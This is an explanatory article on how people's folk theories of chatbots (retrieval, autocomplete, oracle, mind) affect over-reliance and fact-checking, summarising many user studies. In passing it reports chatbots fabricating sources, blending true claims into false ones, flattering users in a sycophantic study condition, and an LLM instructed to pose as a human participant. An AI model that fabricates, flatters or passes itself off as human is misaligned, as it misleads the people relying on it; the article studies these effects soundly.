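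A chatbot can also combine true statements into a false one. If one page offers free entry on the first Monday of the month and another announces late opening on Mondays in December, a chatbot might answer that there is free late opening every Monday and cite both pages. A user who opens either page will find something that seems to match the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues found the same pattern in research reports, where a system would state that techniques worked together when each had only worked separately.

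The claim may also come from the model's weights and merely appear near a link. Amani and colleagues had a judge model rate the accuracy of individual claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47 out of five, and those with no support in the search results averaged 2.84. The unsupported claims most need checking, but they can look the same as the rest on screen.

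Developers can remove most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. Such testing would have exposed some of the invented sources that misled earlier users, but it doesn't detect a working link to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. A user who only hovers over the link to see the site's name will miss that error.

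## Users who think a chatbot is autocomplete

People with the prediction view think a chatbot builds its answer by choosing likely next words, much as a phone suggests how to finish a text message. Unlike the retrieval view, this explains how a chatbot could produce a court case that nobody recorded. If someone asks for a case, words that look like a case are likely to come next. A confident tone, an exact time and a complete reference are also easy to predict, so none of them shows that an answer is true.

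Only 28% of adults chose this explanation in the Searchlight poll, and it was too rare to form a cluster among the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected. It is much more prominent in public debate, where journalists, critics and researchers call chatbots "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots", "a blurry JPEG" of the web or "bullshit generators". The last three phrases were first used to make more specific arguments.

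### Where the slogans came from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely the pieces are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance), appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about training data and accountability. It argues that text from the web overrepresents people who already have power, partly because of who writes it. Surveys it cites found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and that at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. The paper urges developers to collect only as much data as they can document, and it warns that synthetic text would enter public conversation with nobody accountable for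 its truth.

Bender and colleagues' argument about meaning was partly about readers. They argued that people who read a text imagine someone who meant something by it, whether or not anyone did. Fluent text can therefore hide errors. In one case they described, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them". Someone who sees only a fluent translation has no sign that it is wrong. The slogan is an insult to the machine that omits this warning to readers, which is the part of the argument that matters most for over-reliance.

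In a 2023 *New Yorker* article, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. A JPEG takes up less space than the original photograph because it discards fine detail, but it still looks roughly right. If a language model compresses text in a similar way, it should keep the gist and lose exact details such as quotations, dates and page numbers. This makes the comparison more useful than the word "autocomplete" to someone deciding what to check. As a slogan, though, "blurry JPEG" suggests that every answer is a poor copy of some web page, which is close to the retrieval view. Lin points out that models can reproduce passages from their training text but mostly recombine patterns from many sources.

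In 2024, three philosophers argued in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" for ChatGPT's false statements. They used the term in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They were confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit and less sure that it produces hard bullshit.

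They later made the case to a wider audience in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, they wrote, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. ChatGPT, by contrast, produces its false statements by the same process as its true ones, so they consider even its true statements bullshit.

This is a claim about how ChatGPT produces statements, and it leaves open how many of them are false. But calling something bullshit ordinarily means that it isn't true, so someone who picks up only the word may conclude that a chatbot's answers are worthless. The popular version also dropped the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, and a discussion of whether connecting chatbots to databases and search engines would solve the problem, which the philosophers doubted. Without that discussion, their statement that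 nothing in the process checks whether the text is true seems to cover every chatbot, including those that search the web or run a calculation before answering.

### Whether to teach it

Many educators teach next-word prediction as the correct account of how chatbots work, and the Searchlight analysis marked it as the only right one of its four answers. The account is simple and helps people see that a chatbot can make things up. The three philosophers add that accurate language discourages people from treating chatbots as human and makes it harder for those who build or use them to avoid blame.

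Lin puts "just autocomplete" first in a list of six misconceptions about LLMs, each of which starts from something true.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Developers train base models to predict the next token | Further training and tools change what the finished product can do |
| They give the average of the internet | Training captures how likely different continuations are | Bland answers usually reflect the developer's settings |
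| They just memorise their training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, and some products store notes | "Memory" may mean the weights, the conversation or outside storage |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge |
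| They think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task doesn't prove that a model has beliefs, and lacking a human-like mind doesn't make the skill unreal |

Lin agrees that current models predict the next token. The mistake is to treat a description of how developers train a model as a complete account of the finished product. When a product uses search or other tools, the model still predicts each token, but the system can find and use information that the model never learned.

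Lin's strongest example for factual questions is PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers. On a test about the scientific literature, 85.2% of its answers were correct, not counting questions it left unanswered. Experts with PhD-level training scored 73.8% by the same measure, even though they had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

Mathematics is a harder test of the claim that a chatbot is "just" autocomplete. Lin cites 2025 work with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses an LLM to guide a search for solutions. Researchers applied it to 67 problems in fields such as geometry and number theory. In most cases it rediscovered the best-known solution, and in several others it found a better one.

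The better solutions went beyond anything known, so the system can't have copied them or looked them up. Users are wrong to conclude that an LLM can't help solve difficult problems because it only predicts words.

But these results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot's everyday answers are true. The system that produced them also scored each of the model's attempts and could discard the failures. Lin notes that this approach works best when there are explicit criteria for scoring. A chatbot's answer about beekeeping in medieval Wales usually gets no such check, and the user usually sees only one attempt. On Artificial Analysis's hard recall questions, GPT-6.2 Astra still had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026.

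Next-word prediction explains well why a chatbot can make things up, but it is a poor guide to what a chatbot can do. A teacher could keep the explanation without calling the chatbot "just autocomplete" by saying, for example, "It writes its answer a piece at a time, sometimes using pages it has looked up, and the answer can sound right without being true." This is more accurate, but that doesn't show it would help anyone catch an error.

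### Mechanical and human-like descriptions

If human-like language makes people trust machines too much, more mechanical language might help. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, later helped test this idea in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The 954 participants saw short descriptions of invented products, including a tutor, a shopping assistant, drones and self-driving vehicles. The products came in eight pairs. Each participant saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other in mechanical terms. They chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output.

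The wording made almost no difference overall. When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the mechanical one 2,441 times (49%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about computers responded no differently from the rest.

The type of product affected people's preferences more than the wording did. People preferred the human-like versions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, and mostly still did when the researchers changed the type of human-like language. For drones, participants in the first of two surveys preferred the mechanical versions. Many participants distrusted both products in a pair and chose the one that could do less damage. Others filled gaps in the descriptions with their own theories. One trusted a budgeting app over a writing assistant because "computers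 are better with numbers than texts".

These results cast doubt on the idea that careful wording alone reduces trust, but they don't show whether it affects over-reliance. The products didn't exist, so nobody could accept or reject an answer from them. Inie and colleagues also made people choose one product from each pair, which shows which one they preferred but not how much they trusted either. A mechanical description also differs from the prediction view, because a person can read that a system "processes" data without learning that it may produce something false.

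### A short video about next-word prediction

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction view itself. They made three videos about LLMs, loosely based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that behaviour can be explained by a system's physical workings, its purpose, or its beliefs and intentions. The machine video explained how an LLM predicts one word after another, the tool video covered tasks that LLMs are good for, and the companion video presented them as social partners. The videos shared an introduction, conclusion and narrator. A fourth group watched no video.

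The example in the machine video was "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." The narrator explained that an LLM uses clues in the phrase to give every possible next word a probability, then picks one of the most probable, such as "beach" or "mountains". The narrator never mentioned that a likely word could make a sentence false.

The first study, in November 2024, had 470 participants with no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, didn't change how they rated LLMs' mental capacities, whereas the companion video did. Compared with people who watched no video, those who watched the machine video were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale) and felt more positive about LLMs (4.98 against 4.48). Stated trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and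 lowest after the companion video (4.31).

The second study, in August 2025, measured reliance. Its 604 participants used LLMs no more than about twice a week. Each answered eight difficult two-option factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o. The answers cited no sources.

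Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half of all its answers contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer confirmed that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then said the government had completely banned diving there, and then described guided dives.

Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos made no significant difference. Agreement was 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. Participants showed no sign of being able to tell which answers were wrong. Across all groups, they agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones. That gap may be due to chance, or participants may have started with the same misconceptions that the wrong answers expressed.

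The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself.

| Group | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |
| All four groups together | 85% | 62% |

(These are estimates from a statistical model, so the two columns don't average exactly to the overall rates.)

Everyone relied less on contradictory answers, but the drop was significantly larger among people who had watched the machine video. Chen and colleagues suggest that the video may have made them more sceptical.

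That scepticism was about how the answers read. Contradictory answers were right half the time, exactly as often as consistent ones, so a contradiction did not indicate whether Theta had chosen the correct option. Someone who became equally suspicious of all contradictory answers would reject as many additional correct answers as wrong ones, and would score no better.

Across all four groups, participants got 45.1% of questions right when Theta was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself, even though they relied on the contradictory answers much less. The machine video therefore seems to have encouraged closer reading without helping people tell which answers were true. It's also possible that everyone noticed the contradictions equally, but people who had seen the machine video were less willing to overlook them. The agreement rates can't separate these explanations.

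Closer reading could be more useful outside the experiment. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements must be false, which is a good reason to check another source. Participants seem to have recognised this. Across all groups, they wrote a follow-up question for 43% of the contradictory answers and 22% of the consistent ones, and they spent about 20 seconds longer on the contradictory ones. But they couldn't send the question or open a source, so when in doubt they could only guess. Contradictions may also be a better sign of error in real chatbots than in Theta, because the researchers spread Theta's contradictions evenly across right and wrong answers.

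People who had watched the video accepted internally consistent answers at least as often as everyone else. The video therefore gave no protection against false answers that are consistent, such as an invented article with a plausible title, author and summary.

The study can't show that the prediction view itself changed anyone's behaviour, because the researchers asked participants about LLMs' mental capacities, not about how LLMs produce answers. Each extra point in participants' cognitive ratings of LLMs, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Using Theta also seems to have lowered those ratings among people who had watched the tool or companion video. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 5.83 if they hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 if they had. A few minutes with a chatbot that contradicts itself may therefore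 weaken the impression left by a flattering introduction.

### Doubting every answer equally

The view that a chatbot only predicts words doesn't by itself help users decide which answers to check, because it applies to every answer. A chatbot predicts "Paris is the capital of France" in the same way as it predicts the founding date of a village museum. A user who takes this view seriously could check every answer, which would take too long to be worthwhile, or distrust every answer, which is under-reliance.

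Under-reliance does more harm as chatbots improve. A researcher who dismissed PaperQA2 as autocomplete would have ignored a system that was right more often than the experts. Lin finds the same attitude in official guidance. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes several journals, warns authors that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That is true, but Lin objects that the warning treats linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposites. A model can write a fluent sentence that is also correct, especially when the product has retrieved the relevant paper. Lin would rather ask which tools the system used and how someone checked the result against primary sources.

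People with the prediction view may reject too many right answers, but the study by Chen and colleagues provides little evidence of it. The machine video didn't lower overall agreement, but it led people to reject more contradictory answers. Half of those answers were right, so some of the extra rejections were probably mistakes. A short, neutral video may also have a much weaker effect than years of hearing that chatbots are parrots.

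Few people can doubt every answer for long, so many will doubt only the ones that sound wrong, as Shoufan and Esmaeil's students often did. The prediction view implies that this is a poor method, because a system that picks likely words will produce errors that sound likely.

The autocomplete view is more useful to people who also understand when a prediction is likely to be right. Training text repeats the capital of France thousands of times but may mention a little-known museum's founding date once or never, so users have more reason to check the date. Users who think of a chatbot as a blurry JPEG of its training text can also infer that exact details are more likely to be wrong than the gist. Neither rule is reliable, since models also make mistakes about well-documented facts.

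Users also need to know what the product did before it answered. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a list of 60 expenses and asks for the total. If they think it predicts the total as it would any other word, they will add up the figures again. But many chatbots can write and run a short program to do the sum, and when they do, the arithmetic is almost certainly right. An error is more likely to be in the program's input, such as a missing row or a refund counted as a payment. Adding up the figures the chatbot lists will give the same total, so the user needs to compare them with the original list to find the error.

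## Users who treat a chatbot as an oracle or a mind

People who treat a chatbot as an oracle trust its answers without a theory of how it knows them, while people who treat it as a mind trust or doubt it as they would a person. Unlike the retrieval and prediction views, neither view explains where the chatbot's words come from.

One reason people adopt the mind view is that they normally work out what someone thinks by talking with them, and as the In-Mind article points out, a chatbot invites the same approach. People treat many other things as if they had minds, but according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), AI differs because people also act on its suggestions and judge them much as they would judge a person's.

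### Four ways to explain an error

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord must give her two months' notice, and she later learns that the correct period is one month. What she does next may depend on how she explains the mistake. The responses described below are plausible but have not been measured.

| Explanation | View | Likely next step | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception | Oracle | Carry on as before | She has no reason to expect another error |
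| A lie | Mind | Demand a confession, or stop using it | She may reject good answers |
| A lapse | Mind | Tell it to be more careful | Care doesn't supply the missing facts |
| A misunderstanding | Mind | Explain the question again | This helps only if the question was unclear |

A user who treats a chatbot as an oracle hardly trusts it less after one mistake. They never had a theory of why it was right, so the mistake doesn't contradict anything they believed.

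The idea that chatbots lie has had plenty of publicity. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a 2023 press article that presented lying as ChatGPT's most human ability. It objects that such systems merely malfunction rather than lie, but a chatbot can also fabricate without malfunctioning.

It makes sense to explain a colleague's mistake as a lapse, since a colleague who rereads the tenancy rules will often find the mistake. Telling a chatbot to be more careful doesn't give it the rules. It may search for them, or it may generate another answer from the same weights.

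Sometimes the chatbot really has misread the question. If a tenant lives in Scotland and the chatbot answered for England, naming the country will help.

### Asking a chatbot to make the judgement

People also ask chatbots questions that have no right answer, such as whether to leave a job. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask a chatbot to make a personal judgement for them instead of helping them reach their own. They divided such requests into four tasks and defined an oracle role and an alternative role for the chatbot in each.

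| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding yourself or others | Interpreter: says whether a friend's text means she is upset | Contextualiser: lists several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: says whether you were unreasonable | Deliberator: sets out how different people might see it |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: plans your evening | Strategist: suggests some options |
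| Writing | Ghost-writer: writes a message cancelling plans | Editor: makes your own draft warmer |

Because this typology classifies requests rather than beliefs, the number of oracle requests is only a rough guide to how many people hold the oracle view. Someone who has a chatbot write "sorry, I can't make it" is probably saving time and needn't think the chatbot is all-knowing. The typology also leaves out factual questions, where the oracle view could lead people to accept wrong answers.

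A language model sorted the messages. Two experts labelled a sample of 219 messages and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.65 to 0.71 with the model, 0.67 with each other).

### How common these requests are

Cheng and colleagues first analysed about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles.

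Within that group, over 90% of requests for help understanding someone or judging right and wrong were oracle requests, compared with about 45% of requests about choosing what to do and 52–56% of writing requests. People also ask their friends questions like "Is she upset with me?", and few would ask a friend for a list of possible interpretations, so the 90% figure may be less alarming than it sounds.

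To follow individuals over time, the researchers asked people to donate their chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study, donating 140,834 messages dated from December 2022 to August 2026. Among personal questions, the share of oracle requests rose steadily (correlation with time 0.80). Requests for interpretations and requests for decisions became more common, while requests for options became less common.

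The correlation measures how steadily oracle requests rose, not by how much. Their share of all messages went from 7.3% in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, and that trend was not statistically significant. The first figure represents six of 82 messages, from three people, while the last comes from 23,714 messages from all 52. Some of the rise may therefore reflect who had joined by then. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in people's behaviour from changes in who was using chatbots and in the models.

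In the last two years of the donated data, the odds that a work-related message asked for a decision rose by about 35% a year, but ghost-writing, another kind of oracle request, became less common for both work and relationships.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most. Having the chatbot decide what to do was the fourth most common role in their own accounts but the most common in their messages. One participant explained, "Right now I just type what comes to my head." An investigator will therefore learn more about whether users let a chatbot decide things for them by reading their past messages than by asking them.

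### What leads people to ask for a verdict

In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought their partner was another participant, but it was also an LLM, instructed to play a human.

Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. With the AI, 65.4% of people made at least one such request, compared with 51.2% with the supposed human.

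The opening messages weaken this evidence that people treat something as an oracle because they believe it is an AI. People wrote them before seeing any reply, so the partner's style couldn't have affected them. The rates were 29.7% and 26.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Most of the difference appeared later. If each person sent about seven messages, the rate after the first was roughly 18% with the declared AI and 9% with the supposed human. By then, the partners' different styles may have led to different requests. People may also have felt awkward about repeatedly asking a stranger what to do.

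Before the conversation, people in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI. Those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of making an oracle request. People usually associate warmth with other people, so the same users may often see a chatbot as both an oracle and a mind. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people ask chatbots for verdicts because they see chatbots as both warm and competent, but the researchers scored the metaphors for warmth and positivity, not competence.

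People who made an oracle request changed their minds more during the conversation than those who didn't (1.16 versus 0.89 on the study's scale), perhaps because they were already more open to influence. Knowing that their partner was an AI did not affect how much people changed their minds.

A three-week experiment with 1,015 people gives better evidence that a chatbot's replies affect what people ask for. Each person used a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them or one that did neither, and chance decided which. Cheng and colleagues analysed the 95,405 messages:

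| Chatbot | Oracle requests |
|---|---|
| Affirming (sycophantic) | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

The difference is about one extra oracle request per 100 messages, roughly a quarter more than with the balanced chatbot. Contradicting people had the same effect as agreeing with them, so flattery alone can't explain the difference. A chatbot that readily takes sides may encourage people to ask it to. Oracle requests also rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot but not with the balanced one, though this doesn't prove that the two trends differed.

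### Over-reliance when no answer is right

Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong answer, but researchers can't mark an answer to "Should I quit my job?" as wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore study how people involve the chatbot in a decision. They worry that people give up judgements they would benefit from making themselves, but they don't say which judgements those are, and they didn't measure harm.

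An oracle request also doesn't show what the person did with the reply. Someone who asks "Should I quit?", reads "yes" and feels dismayed has learned that they want to stay. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected their existing preferences. People may be less likely to notice their own preference after a confident, personalised reply than after a coin toss, because the reply comes with reasons.

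One possible standard for over-reliance is whether people are happy with their own habits. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 of the 52 donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four said they used it less than they would like. The most common change they planned, mentioned by 19, was to rely less on AI as an oracle. The study didn't check whether they made the changes they planned.

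Many personal questions contain factual ones. The decision to quit a job, for example, may depend on how much notice the contract requires, and a chatbot can get that wrong. Researchers can test users' reliance on the chatbot's factual answer in the usual way, by planting an error.

### Knowing little about AI and finding it magical

AI may seem more impressive to people who know less about how it works. In the seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Most people expect the opposite, as did all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at an insurance company.

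In one study, 1,006 people representative of the US population took a 25-question test about AI, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or suggesting what to do on a date. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point weaker preference for AI on a seven-point scale.

People who scored lower also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", which Tully and colleagues think explains their enthusiasm. It probably explains only part of it, since they estimate that magical perceptions accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 points, or roughly 10–30%. One of the statements, that AI "seems to conjure answers out of thin air", was also ambiguous, because a person who has caught a chatbot inventing a source might well agree with it as a criticism.

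People can find AI magical without thinking it is always right. In another study, of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI found it more magical but also rated it as less capable and feared it more. This doesn't fit the oracle view, because people who hold it would expect a chatbot to be highly capable.

The type of task also mattered in the final study, which again had 1,006 people. Those who knew less about AI were keener on using it for work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while those who knew more were keener on using it for work such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources. Answering factual questions is more like fact-checking, so these results don't suggest that people who know little about AI will be especially eager to ask it for facts.

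People who are willing to use AI also may not accept its errors, and none of these studies planted errors to test this. The closest to a test was a study of 234 undergraduates, who chose from five levels of AI use for writing assignments, the highest being to hand in the AI's work unchanged. Students who knew less about AI tended to choose higher levels. But a higher level didn't always mean less checking, because the second-highest included checking the facts and the levels below it didn't mention checking.

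### Believing that a chatbot thinks or feels

Users who see a chatbot as a mind may credit it with intelligence, feelings or both, and these beliefs relate differently to reliance. Colombatto and colleagues compared these beliefs with how people used advice supposedly from ChatGPT in a quiz about countries' populations. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers and was right about 62% of the time, as often as the participants themselves.

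People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Among those who thought it had almost no feelings, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher on a 100-point scale switched about three percentage points more often. People who believed it could feel things like happiness or guilt switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

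They add that feelings could matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health, which a quiz about populations can't test. The link between warm metaphors and oracle requests is consistent with this, although a person can see a chatbot as warm without believing it feels anything.

Switching answers more often did not change people's overall accuracy. The study's averages imply that advice contradicting a participant's answer was right about half the time, and that participants accepted roughly 60% of it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart. Someone who thought ChatGPT highly intelligent therefore probably accepted about as much extra wrong advice as extra right advice. With a more accurate chatbot, the same belief would have raised their score.

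These correlations don't show that changing someone's beliefs about a chatbot's mind would change how much they rely on it. The companion video that Chen and colleagues tested made people think LLMs had more of both kinds of capacity, but it didn't significantly change how often people agreed with an LLM.

### Expecting a chatbot to have human patterns of skill

People who treat a chatbot as a mind can misjudge it even when they pay close attention to its performance. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because people learn the simpler kind first, so it is reasonable to judge a human tutor's ability from a few answers. Chatbots don't learn in that order, and their skills can have surprising gaps.

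*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), as a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after they have seen its answer to question *x′*.

They illustrate the problem with two models; the numbers are added here. Suppose a user has 40 questions on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user tries each model on one arithmetic question and one multivariable calculus question, then decides what to use it for.

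| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial questions | Arithmetic right, calculus wrong | Both right |
| User's conclusion | It can do arithmetic | It can do all of this maths |
| Questions the user then asks | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 30 |

Model B can answer every question that model A can, and more, but its user ends up with 30 wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user would be better off with model A. The user would have found the gap by asking one test question on single-variable calculus, but someone who expects a model's skills to follow human patterns has no reason to ask one.

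To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds. Using a statistical model of the judgements, they estimated that the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

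Real models often broke the patterns people expected. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical puzzle in which the players started in different positions.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst (0.379) when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

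The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The much weaker model Alpaca scored best under the stricter weighting, at 0.392, so the gap was tiny. That weighting depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so the scores imply that people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. False confidence was a problem with all of them and scarcely worse with GPT-4. These expectations also came from a small language model trained on the survey, not from people judging each model.

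*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. On maths tasks where ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people find them, participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and the mistake could persist after they had seen many results. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, fewer people adopted it where they shouldn't have. This is more direct evidence than correlations that seeing a chatbot as a mind contributes to misplaced reliance, although deciding to use a tool is different from accepting a particular wrong answer.

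People make a related mistake about a model's preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants expected a chatbot to choose as they would, and they predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the chatbot's.

Two papers from 2026 discuss why such mistakes happen. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, including monitoring their own work, so human intuitions about what else they can do are far off. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that people who credit a model with a general ability to reason may be more likely to infer broad competence from one success than people who see that success as skill at a particular task. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on users.

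People also expect experts to know where their expertise ends. A good mathematician will probably say she has no idea when a village museum opened, but a chatbot that has just solved a difficult maths problem may give a date even if it has no reliable basis for one.

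## Predicting when users will check

Someone who suspects that a chatbot is wrong won't necessarily check its answer, because checking takes time and may not reveal the error. A simple rule can help predict when people will bother. It is an illustration rather than a measured law, and few people would do the sum. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, in the user's opinion, that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would expose the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking.

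Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot when her train leaves. If the answer is wrong, she will wait an hour for the next one, so *L* is 60 minutes. Checking the operator's timetable takes two minutes and would expose only 80% of errors, because the timetable may omit last-minute changes. The check is worthwhile if *p* is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4%. If she instead spends the two minutes asking the same chatbot again, and that exposes only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.1 × 60), or about 33%.

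Asking again usually takes more like ten seconds, which brings the threshold down to about 3%. A weak check can therefore be worth making because it is so cheap. The danger is that she will read too much into the result. If she starts with a *p* of 20%, and right answers always pass the check, then after a pass *p* should be

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*).

This comes to about 5% for the timetable and 18% for asking again. Getting the same answer again should barely reassure her, however firmly the chatbot states it.

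The rule assumes that the user can still correct an error after finding it. It also leaves out checks that make the user doubt a correct answer.

### How each theory changes the sum

Users decide whether to check based on what they believe *p* and *d* to be, but a check's success depends on the true *d*. Folk theories can distort both beliefs, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

A passenger with the retrieval view thinks the chatbot got the time from a timetable. For an ordinary Tuesday, she might put *p* at 2%, so she doesn't check and will miss a made-up time. For a public holiday, she might put *p* at 10% because the stored timetable may not cover holidays, so she checks. She may also think that asking again sends the chatbot back to the timetable, and so believe that *d* is 0.8 when it is really 0.1.

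The prediction view raises *p* for every answer. If she sets *p* at 20%, she will look up the train. But if she is consistent, she will also check every other answer where an error could lose her more than 12.5 minutes, including answers about well-known facts. Many people would soon give up checking this much. The view does give her a reason to doubt that a second prediction confirms the first.

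For a user who holds the oracle view, *p* is close to zero. If *p* is 0.5%, looking something up is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 500 minutes, or over eight hours. This user will check when the stakes are very high and hardly ever otherwise.

Someone with the mind view bases *p* on how capable and honest the chatbot seems. As in the research by Vafa and colleagues, one success can make another seem likely, so a chatbot that has just planned a complicated journey may seem unlikely to get a departure time wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" also seems like a good check to this user, because an honest person would think again.

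### What sets off a check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) use chatbots for their own work. Each thought aloud while working for 30 minutes on a task they had already planned, then gave an interview. They didn't know in advance that the study was about verification.

The study identified seven influences on checking: the type of task, how important checking seemed, its benefits and drawbacks, how accurate the answer looked, how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, whether the answer appeared relevant, and whether the conversation stayed consistent. Most can be treated as changes in the rule's *p*, *L* or *c*.

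When people checked often depended on the stakes. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a thesis, paper or similar work. This saves time if they never use most of the answers, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never get around to checking. Six participants also noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter. She did check the summary's account of where the paper's data came from, because she needed to know that.

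Participants also checked when an answer clashed with what they knew, much as CNTI's interviewees checked when they were surprised or the stakes were high. But people can only be surprised about subjects they know something about. Participants checked parts of the summaries of papers they knew, and often accepted summaries of papers they didn't. One accepted a term she had never heard of, saying, "So this is, I guess, useful." Participants therefore tended to check the answers they could already judge, and not those where they were least likely to notice an error. However, four participants insisted on checking regardless of how much they knew, and the woman who accepted the new term had earlier looked for sources because she knew so little about the topic.

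The same feature of an answer could reassure one person and worry another. Neatly formatted references pleased one participant, but another distrusted them because they had encountered "phantom" ones before. Two participants checked bold, unreferenced claims, so a confident tone doesn't always discourage checking.

People became less careful after a check succeeded. One participant checked a quotation, found both halves of it in the paper, and didn't check the next two. Answers that began by paraphrasing the question seemed relevant at first, and some participants blamed their own wording when the rest was about something else.

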